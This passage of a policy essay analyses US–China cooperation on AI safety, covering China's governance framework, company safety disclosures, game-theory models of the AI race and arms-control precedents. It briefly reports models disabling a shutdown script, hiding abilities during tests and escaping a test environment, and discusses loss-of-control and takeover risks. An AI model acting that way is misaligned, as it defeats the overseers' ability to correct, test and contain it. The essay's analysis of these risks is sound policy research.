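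### China's registration system and its new framework

A Chinese company whose online service could sway public opinion must file its algorithm and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan describes China's AI rules as the world's most extensive, with compulsory registration and testing and with technical standards that companies, academics and officials write together. The early rules focused on controlling information. Newer ones cover labels for AI-made content and companion chatbots. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry bulletin, reported that the national standards authority had commissioned a compulsory safety standard for AI agents in July 2026 and that the planning agency would speed up work on an AI law.

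The fullest official statement on frontier risks is the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published on September 14 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Thorbecke writes that it explicitly adds loss of control, but the 2025 version had already covered that. The newer material is more concrete and includes a boxed passage about models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. The preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control.

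The framework also acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. But it calls innovation the first priority, and it lists export controls among the security risks because they cut off supplies of chips and software. An American official could refuse to sign it over those positions while agreeing with almost everything in it about runaway models.

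CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, describes a planned system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators make spot checks. In the report, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre acknowledges that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. This is a large gap, because safety tests are mainly meant to measure how strong those safeguards are.

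### What Chinese companies publish

Chinese developers used to publish very little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently Chinese, between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. In July 2025, industry groups added frontier risks and international cooperation to an earlier set of voluntary commitments, and the organisers said they would follow up with disclosure and testing (IT之家, 2025).

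Chinese AI companies changed their safety practices noticeably in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese company had done before. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company also limited the cybersecurity material in the training data to make the model less useful to attackers. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

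Chinese researchers test for these dangers too. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published test results for several risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. For each risk, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. None of the models tested crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulating people. Thorbecke writes that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University more recently tested five leading open-weight models and found early forms of the abilities a model would need to escape control.

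These changes are the best evidence for Sheehan's approach, because the companies made them without any agreement between the governments. The companies' motives are less clear. Thorbecke attributes the changes to both the debate abroad and pressure at home, and points out that the Communist Party is obsessed with control and so has little reason to tolerate AI systems that nobody controls.

### American tests and the orders of June 2026

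The American and Chinese systems have opposite strengths and weaknesses. By 2024 the leading American laboratories were testing for dangerous capabilities and had written policies on how to respond to the results. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release on its own initiative. But federal law does not openly require companies to pass such tests, and the executive order of June 2 only invites developers to submit their models. The administration's review rules may be stricter in practice, but they are unpublished, so foreigners can learn little from them.

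Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reads the order and the memorandum together as placing AI safety firmly within national security. That makes Washington take AI safety more seriously, but it also makes the test results harder to share with China.

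Beijing can compel companies to submit to tests, but it does not yet have good enough tests for dangers from frontier AI. American testers have better methods but depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China's registration and standards systems, though he does not want it to copy Chinese rules, many of which conflict with free speech.

### Research that rivals could share

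In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this precedent in asking which AI safety research could also benefit both sides without revealing sensitive information.

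They consider four dangers of joint work. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or reveal secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers are trying to protect. A partner might also misuse shared equipment or hide a backdoor in it. The table shows how these dangers apply to four areas of research.

| Area | Work that rivals could share | Main danger | Judgement |
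|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim about a model or data centre | Revealing hardware or security details; hidden backdoors | Less difficult |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for protecting model weights | Governments bending standards to suit their own industries | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Testing software; a shared computing cluster | Using the computers to build more capable models | More difficult |
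| Evaluations | Methods for measuring what a model can do | Teaching a rival how to get more out of its own models | More difficult |

The judgements are based on argument and examples rather than measured leaks from past projects. They also vary within each area. For instance, general testing software reveals almost nothing, but a shared computing cluster could be used to train a model that designs weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals should not avoid the harder areas altogether.

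Agreeing on a common definition of an incident looks like the best first step. It would reveal no technical secrets, and the new incident channel needs such a definition.

### When a test helps to build the ability

Sheehan most wants the two countries to exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, which is the area where sharing is riskiest. A good test needs tasks, a way to score them, and techniques for drawing out everything the model can do. A developer who wants the dangerous ability can use the score as a target. The techniques are even riskier to share, because they can improve a model directly. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks. Testers found this useful, and developers then built the instruction into some of their products.

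Suppose American testers have a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network. They could safely tell Chinese officials that they run this test before release and what result would make them hold a model back. Sharing the software that records the results would also be fairly harmless. The test tasks are more sensitive, since a company could train its next model on them to raise its score. The prompts and tools that testers use to get the best performance from a model would be the most sensitive to share.

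Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a 2% gain in capability would outweigh the safety benefit if it were all in designing pathogens. Where direct exchange is too risky, he suggests the two sides discuss their general approach to testing.

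Bucknall and colleagues suggest limiting joint evaluations to less sensitive model behaviors, such as producing false or biased content. Researchers could also try to make tests more reliable, for example by checking whether the questions had leaked into a model's training data. These limits would prevent most of the harm that joint testing could cause, but they would also exclude the dangers that led the governments to talk, such as AI agents escaping human control.

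China has its own reservations. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours exchanging evaluation methods but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". In the same newsletter, Xiao suggests joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each country could work through the same hypothetical accident with its own staff, then tell the other what went wrong. This would reveal much less than letting foreign testers examine a model.

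### The scientists' meetings

Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. Some of the best-known scientists also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao founded the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

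Participants at the Beijing meeting in March 2024 agreed on five red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without approval, helping to develop weapons and deceiving regulators. Participants at the Venice meeting later that year recommended research on verification, and the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception by AI. The statement from the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill might be able to use some cyberattack methods now limited to states, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It called on countries to work together against such attacks and the biological misuse of AI.

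The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is older and focuses more on policy. Private foundations fund it, and it has held 12 rounds since it began in October 2019. It last updated its glossary of American and Chinese terms in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that such meetings survived the political freeze because they never depended on government money or sponsorship.

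The same independence limits the American participants' influence in Washington. Li says that they and the analysts who brief Congress on competition with China mostly work separately, and that there is no process for adding the glossary's definitions to American technical standards. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whose views they are expressing.

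It is hard to show that any of these statements changed policy. Like the Beijing scientists in 2024, Framework 3.0 warns of models that deceive their testers, but it attributes its examples to industry reports. Xiao proposed emergency contact points for AI incidents three weeks before the presidents announced a channel, but American officials had been exploring one since the spring. The scientists may well have made these ideas familiar to officials in both capitals, but neither government has publicly adopted the five red lines.

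### The race itself

Companies and countries that do safety work at home still have a reason to hurry. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing to race, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone slowed down. Laboratories have a similar reason not to disclose failures, since a report makes others safer but embarrasses the laboratory and may show attackers where to look. Zhang and Du do not propose slowing the race and ask only for narrow cooperation, such as containing AI-driven cyber incidents before they spread through shared software.

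Parallel action would help if each country were rushing partly because it wrongly believed the other was ignoring safety. American companies sometimes defend their pace by pointing to China, and evidence of serious Chinese testing weakens that argument. But better information could also show that a rival is about to catch up, which would add to the pressure to rush.

The difficulty is greatest when a test finds an alarming problem. An American company with a lead of three to nine months could spend a few extra weeks on repairs and still be ahead. If the repairs needed a year, the US government would have to accept losing the lead for safety, with no promise that a Chinese company with the same problem would wait. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, therefore wants the two countries to slow the race and open direct channels between their companies and researchers.

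Sheehan regards a binding agreement as a bonus and admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. He does not say what evidence should persuade them that the approach had failed.

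## Whether the two sides want the same outcome

Zhang and Du call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, which implies that each government would like both to slow down and races only because it cannot count on the other to do so. If they are right, the obstacle is a lack of trust, and inspection might help. But it cannot help if one government would rather race even when the other offers to stop.

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states cooperate with no authority above them, Oye (1985) argues that when two states are in conflict, the more likely explanation is that they have no common interest, a situation he calls deadlock. He recommends considering this possibility before asking why they failed to act on a common interest.

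Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that show how much each player values each outcome. The payoffs in the tables below are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the story that goes with the game, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In the AI version, each country chooses between racing and restraint, which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The American payoff is listed first.

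| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, T is the payoff for racing alone (5), R for joint restraint (3), P for racing together (1) and S for restraint while the other side races (0). The United States does better by racing whether China restrains itself (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, when joint restraint would have given them 3 each.

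Governments make this choice again and again, which gives them a way out. Suppose each restrains itself as long as the other does, but races for ever after the first breach. John Nash noted in the early 1950s that this permanent retaliation can hold if the game has no known end. It works only if the players care enough about the future. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of payoff in the next round is worth today. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

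δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If a round lasts a year, each government has to value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, which most governments could probably do.

Restraint is much harder to sustain if one side could win the whole contest by racing while the other holds back. If that win were worth 20, the threshold would rise to 17/19, or about 0.89. The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round, so even a perfectly patient government would cheat if it thought the contest had more than about a one-in-ten chance of ending each year. Slow detection raises the threshold further, because a government that cheats collects the prize for several rounds before the other retaliates.

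Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that the standard repeated game fits AGI badly because AGI would arrive only once and end the game. In their alternative model, two countries invest in every round, and any round might produce AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. So restraint is easiest to agree on while AGI still looks distant, when fewer people think restraint is needed.

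### A catastrophe that both would suffer

So far, the only drawback of racing has been the other side's reaction. Suppose now that a country racing alone has a probability q of losing control of its system, which would reduce each country's payoff by L = 20. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 20q on average, which is more than joint restraint is worth only if q is below (T − R)/L = 2/20, or 10%. Above that, a government that trusted the other to hold back would have no reason to cheat. At 20%, the payoffs are as follows.

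| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| United States races | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who expects the others to leave does better by chasing a rabbit. Joint restraint is now stable without any threat of punishment, but so is racing together, because a country that expects its rival to race gets −3 by racing and −4 by holding back. The payoffs in the table are based on the assumption that two racers are no more likely than one to cause the catastrophe. If two racers raised the risk from 20% to 30%, racing together would be worth −5, and each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

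A deal also requires less trust if the United States thinks loss of control is more likely. If it puts that risk at 20%, it should hold back when it sees at least about a 33% chance that China will too. If it puts the risk at 12%, that chance would need to be about 71%.

The size of the prize matters as much as the risk:

| Payoff for racing alone | Discount factor needed, with no catastrophe | Risk at which racing alone stops paying, if the catastrophe costs 20 | The same, if it costs 200 |
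|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 85% | 8.5% |

Two people who both think AI has a 10% chance of escaping control can still disagree about whether to race to build it, because one expects the winner to rule the world and the other expects the winner only to earn some extra export revenue.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates the risk of catastrophe at which the race becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In his view, a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but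 building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a country that held back and lost could not retaliate.

The essay is right that how bad losing would be does not affect the threshold, but Ash's worry still applies to how confident the United States must be of Chinese restraint. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, before counting any catastrophe, the confidence needed at a risk of 20% rises from 33% to 91%. The game would still be a stag hunt, but hardly anyone has that much confidence in a rival.

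Abraham and colleagues find a similar threshold. In their model, rushing raises a country's chance of coming first, and the gain is the extra chance multiplied by the difference between first and second prize. If rushing raises the chance from 50% to 70% and the prizes differ by 10, the gain is 2. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared harm from rushing exceeds that gain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

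*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also considers how far apart the rivals are. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, its formulas imply that a joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At about nine times, each would pause even if the other raced. If one country has a large lead, it has room to pause, but the follower may keep racing because it sees its only chance to overtake.

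Losing control of a superintelligence would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, so governments that accepted the 15% figure would already have good reason to negotiate a pause. They are not negotiating one, which suggests that they think the risk is much lower or have not thought about it in this way. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, polls and Biden's 2023 order on safety testing. Trump has since revoked that order, so their evidence of rising concern is stronger for scientists and the public than for the US government.

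### The argument from the racers' own premises

Advocates of a race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get there first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that the advantage would be decisive but argues that this makes racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

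The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming might attack the data centres or try to steal the model. The second is loss of control. Only a very sudden jump in ability could give one country a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. But methods of control are also most likely to fail during a sudden jump, and the result would be a system stronger than its owner's army. The third is that the few people in charge of such a system could use it against their own country's institutions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

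Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They assign a payoff of 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to racing together and 0 to restraint alone. With those payoffs, restraint is a government's better choice as long as it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will also hold back. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

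The argument shows convincingly that even if superintelligence would be decisive, it does not follow that a state must race to build it. But the payoffs are assumptions, and the conclusion depends mostly on the gap between 10 and 2. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the chance of losing control, although the choice between racing and restraint depends heavily on it. They also treat the concentration of power as bad for the state, but the officials who would hold that power might not see it that way.

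*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's objection that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. Any government that takes superintelligence seriously will also see that a lag of a few months could be permanent.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. The same government would hold back if an agreement could bring the 20% risk below 10%, so even in this case the decision depends on how likely Washington thinks China is to build superintelligence.

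Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the premise that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. If they are right, the arguments for restraint and for a reckless race are both less urgent. Ordinary competition over better products would remain, and Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that arms control could cover AI in general.

### Deadlock

In a deadlock, at least one side would rather both sides race than both hold back. Swapping those two payoffs in the first table gives the simplest deadlock.

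| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither government wants the deal, so retaliation and inspection are irrelevant. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a country likely to win can be in deadlock, preferring no deal, even when its rival is not, if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is low enough. The United States might see its position this way.

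"Joint restraint" in the tables could also mean either of two deals. Under a freeze, neither country would train a model stronger than those it has now, and China would stay three to nine months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Under a ceiling set at today's American level, Chinese companies could catch up within the year, ending the American lead. A government might prefer one of these deals to racing but prefer racing to the other, so two governments that both wanted to slow down could still deadlock over how to do it.

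### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent made his remark that "the Chinese won't pause" at a September event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, where he also said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Someone who believes this expects a very large gain from winning and a terrible loss from falling behind, and these are the two things that make restraint hardest.

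Bessent's reason for not pausing is more hopeful than it sounds. In a deadlock, China's actions would be irrelevant. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a country races if its rival does, which is the reason he gave. The two games differ in what the United States would do if China stopped, and his remark leaves that open. The Center for American Progress says Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation or might change nothing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) attributes Trump's reluctance to add guardrails to his wish to preserve American leadership. That reluctance sounds closer to deadlock.

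Bessent's claim about China is an untested prediction. The Center for American Progress urged the American delegation to ask Beijing whether it was open to slowing development, but there is no public record that anyone did so at the September talks. A Chinese official could make the same prediction about the Americans with at least as much evidence, and if each government races because of its prediction, both predictions will come true.

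Short pauses are possible without China. After their agents attacked outside systems in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models, and mostly restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Bessent has a stronger case against a long pause by the United States alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that this would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and a follower only months behind would catch up. Both companies have since spoken in favour of coordinated pacing, but neither has adopted a formal pause by itself. This is consistent with a stag hunt, but a company that never expected to have to slow down could also speak in favour of coordination.

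Bessent's other remarks suggest he sees cooperation and racing as compatible. Eight days after ruling out a pause, he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but called more cooperation with Beijing desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

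He also thinks the talks depend on an American lead, because China would have less reason to talk if it were ahead. The evidence for this is limited. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly showed little interest in runaway AI. Changes by 2026 included Mythos and the escaped agents. The model by Roussel and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. It treats near-equality as the most dangerous position, which favours keeping a lead, but a large lead gives the follower a reason to keep racing.

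### What Beijing is racing for

Sullivan attributed China's lack of interest in 2024 to its companies' focus on using AI in industry. Abraham and colleagues likewise mention evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading them through its economy. If so, China loses less by coming second, because a country can benefit from AI invented elsewhere.

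The best evidence for this view is that Chinese companies, with the state's encouragement, publish the weights of many of their strongest models. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let companies give away the models leading up to it. China's offers to other countries also concern training and access.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with investments of more than $53 billion, although much of that money would presumably also serve ordinary cloud customers. Alibaba has since kept its most powerful model closed, and the heads of other Chinese laboratories complain that they lack the chips to keep up. The state seems to be pursuing economic use first, while tolerating and partly financing companies that aim higher. Even that priority would not make Beijing easy to restrain,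 because a country that wants AI in every factory still wants models close to the best, and a freeze would keep China behind.

The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the party probably expects the danger to come from an American laboratory rushing out a model. Restraining Chinese companies would not remove that danger, so China would benefit from American restraint and might offer something in return.

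The two governments may still estimate the risk very differently. Suppose Washington thinks a country racing alone has a 15% chance of losing control and Beijing thinks 5%. With the payoffs used above, racing alone is worth 2 to the United States and 4 to China, compared with 3 for joint restraint. The United States would keep the bargain and China would be tempted to break it, even though the danger is the same for both. Evidence might then achieve more than concessions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that honestly showing what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence China". The Center for American Progress proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, but Chinese officials might conclude only that OpenAI was careless.

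Different game-theory models fit different parts of the rivalry. Both governments want to keep the most dangerous AI models away from terrorists, and both gain from quick warnings, so on these subjects they are close to harmony. On the overall speed of development, Trump's statements suggest deadlock, while Bessent's suggest a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. China's preference is unknown, partly because nobody has publicly offered it a specific deal.

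### Trading chips for safety

If China gains too little from restraint to agree to it, the United States could offer something else China wants. Beijing's main request is looser controls on AI chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's most powerful chips, but as of May it had not allowed exports of more advanced chips such as the B30A, according to the news site Domino Theory.

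Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider such a trade. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that, since they did not stop China from building powerful AI, they should be open to compromise. Chips are also one of the few things Washington can offer that Beijing clearly values. In the tables, offering them would raise China's payoff for joint restraint, which could make an agreement possible even if China's preferences would otherwise produce deadlock.

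McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, believes that Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap. He would combine talks on safety with tighter controls. Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument is consistent with the finding that near-equality encourages racing. A deal on chips might secure Chinese safety measures but also make the race closer.

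Timing is another problem, because Washington cannot easily take chips back once they are in Chinese data centres, while Beijing could drop a testing rule overnight. One of Oye's general remedies is to spread the benefits over time, so that each side still has something to lose. For example, Washington could license 50,000 chips each quarter, but only after Chinese regulators had shown that companies were holding back models that failed a hacking test. If China stopped testing after the first delivery, it would keep those 50,000 chips but get no more. This limits the damage from a breach, but it works only if Washington can tell whether the tests are real.

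Tightening the controls could also hurt safety talks. Triolo warns that the talks become harder if Washington publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes.

The Shenzhen summit was a rough test of that warning, because Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. Xi still met Trump, and the White House came away with its unexplained guardrails. China was evidently willing to keep talking as the controls tightened, at least when tariff cuts were on offer at the same meeting. But Beijing gives up little by talking, and neither Triolo's warning nor McGuire's strategy has yet been put to the harder test of a Chinese decision to hold back a model.

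## Why states resist enforceable rules

If China held back a model at the United States' request, the Americans would want to be sure that nobody in China was training a replacement. The Chinese would want the same assurance about American laboratories. Each side would need a way to inspect the other and a penalty for cheating, but neither government has accepted inspections or penalties in any text on AI. This reluctance predates AI, as governments have rarely agreed to limit their weapons, even in arms races that were very expensive for both sides.

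### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) find in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating only partly explains why states resist enforceable rules. A government can prove that it isn't cheating by letting foreigners look wherever they like, but inspectors looking for a banned weapon also see other things, such as how well a base is defended.

Their mathematical model has two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. A deal must meet two requirements. The watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay, and it must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The state that might cheat will keep its word if

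δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheating state loses when the deal ends. G is how much better off that state is with the weapon than if caught and punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ is the discount factor.

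With invented values of 3 for S, 6 for G, 0.1 for k and 0.9 for δ, a detection chance of about 20% is enough to deter secret work that has a 20% chance of success in each round. If the chance of success doubles to 40%, the detection chance has to rise to about 60%. But if any access that gave the rival more than a 45% chance of detection would also reveal enough to make an attack tempting, a deal could cover only the slower programme. Inspections strong enough to deter the faster one would exceed that limit.

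In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection could reveal cheating and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, no matter how decisive the weapon was. But the model treats arming only as an expense, and they acknowledge that it leaves out limits that sacrifice civilian benefits. A limit on frontier AI would sacrifice much civilian value, so even inspection that revealed only cheating might not be enough to make a deal possible.

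Arms control between the world wars supports this idea. The great powers limited battleships without any inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspection. Britain objected partly because inspectors would have discovered how little war material it had, a shortage the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

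A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, which it planned to resume once sanctions ended, yet it still obstructed inspectors. They wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that protected him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

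China might also have a weakness to hide. Inspectors who counted the chips in its data centres would learn how much computing power it has and perhaps which chips had evaded export controls. American companies would worry more about revealing their training methods and the weights of their closed models, since anyone who copied the weights would have the product. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a closed state because outsiders already know less about it. This suggests that China would resist more, as the Soviet Union did. But the US government now runs classified tests of frontier models, so American laboratories increasingly hold military secrets too.

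*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements were hardest to reach when outsiders could not easily tell military uses from civilian ones and the technology was used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Cyber weapons and drones meet both conditions, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to meet them too. Nuclear technology meets only the first. Reactors can serve a weapons programme, but they are separate from most other activities, so countries could admit inspectors without exposing much else.

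Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable", which may be too strong. They are writing about military applications, where the evidence of a system's purpose is in its code. A limit on training the largest models would apply to a few companies and their huge data centers, though whether inspectors could check compliance without seeing the code is a technical question. For technologies like AI, they suggest restricting how states use them rather than whether states possess them, but then nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

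### The Baruch Plan and the fear of being locked in

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed putting atomic energy under international control, with penalties for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union countered with its own plan five days later. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, ten members of the UN commission voted for the report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, and the US Department of Energy describes it as a dead letter by early 1947.

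The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan was a large part of the problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and required nothing comparable from the United States at that stage. Washington could have learned how much uranium the Soviets had, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that this made Moscow give up its only two cards first, by revealing its uranium resources and the state of its research.

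Confidence also made each side less willing to compromise. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the good uranium to catch up soon. Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, thought he could catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

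Enforceable rules face a commitment problem because the leader cannot convincingly promise to share its advantage later, nor can the follower promise to stay behind. Vaynman and Volpe think China now seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. Beijing would therefore find it hard to accept a freeze on AI capabilities at their present level.

Rivals seem more likely to agree when they are nearly equal. A French adviser at the talks recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union proposed something very like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1947, but the proposal was rejected. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on that treaty in 1968, when both had large arsenals to keep. But it mostly restrained countries without bombs, so it is better evidence that two leading powers can agree to limit others than that they can agree to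 limit themselves.

A public offer of inspection is not much evidence that a state is willing to stop its own programme, especially when the offer lacks details. Soviet archives show that in October 1946 a scientific adviser told Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. Within weeks Stalin had told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary" and approved a proposal for special inspection bodies, while his bomb programme continued.

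Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had so many problems that fixing one of them would not have saved it. They doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied Washington without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

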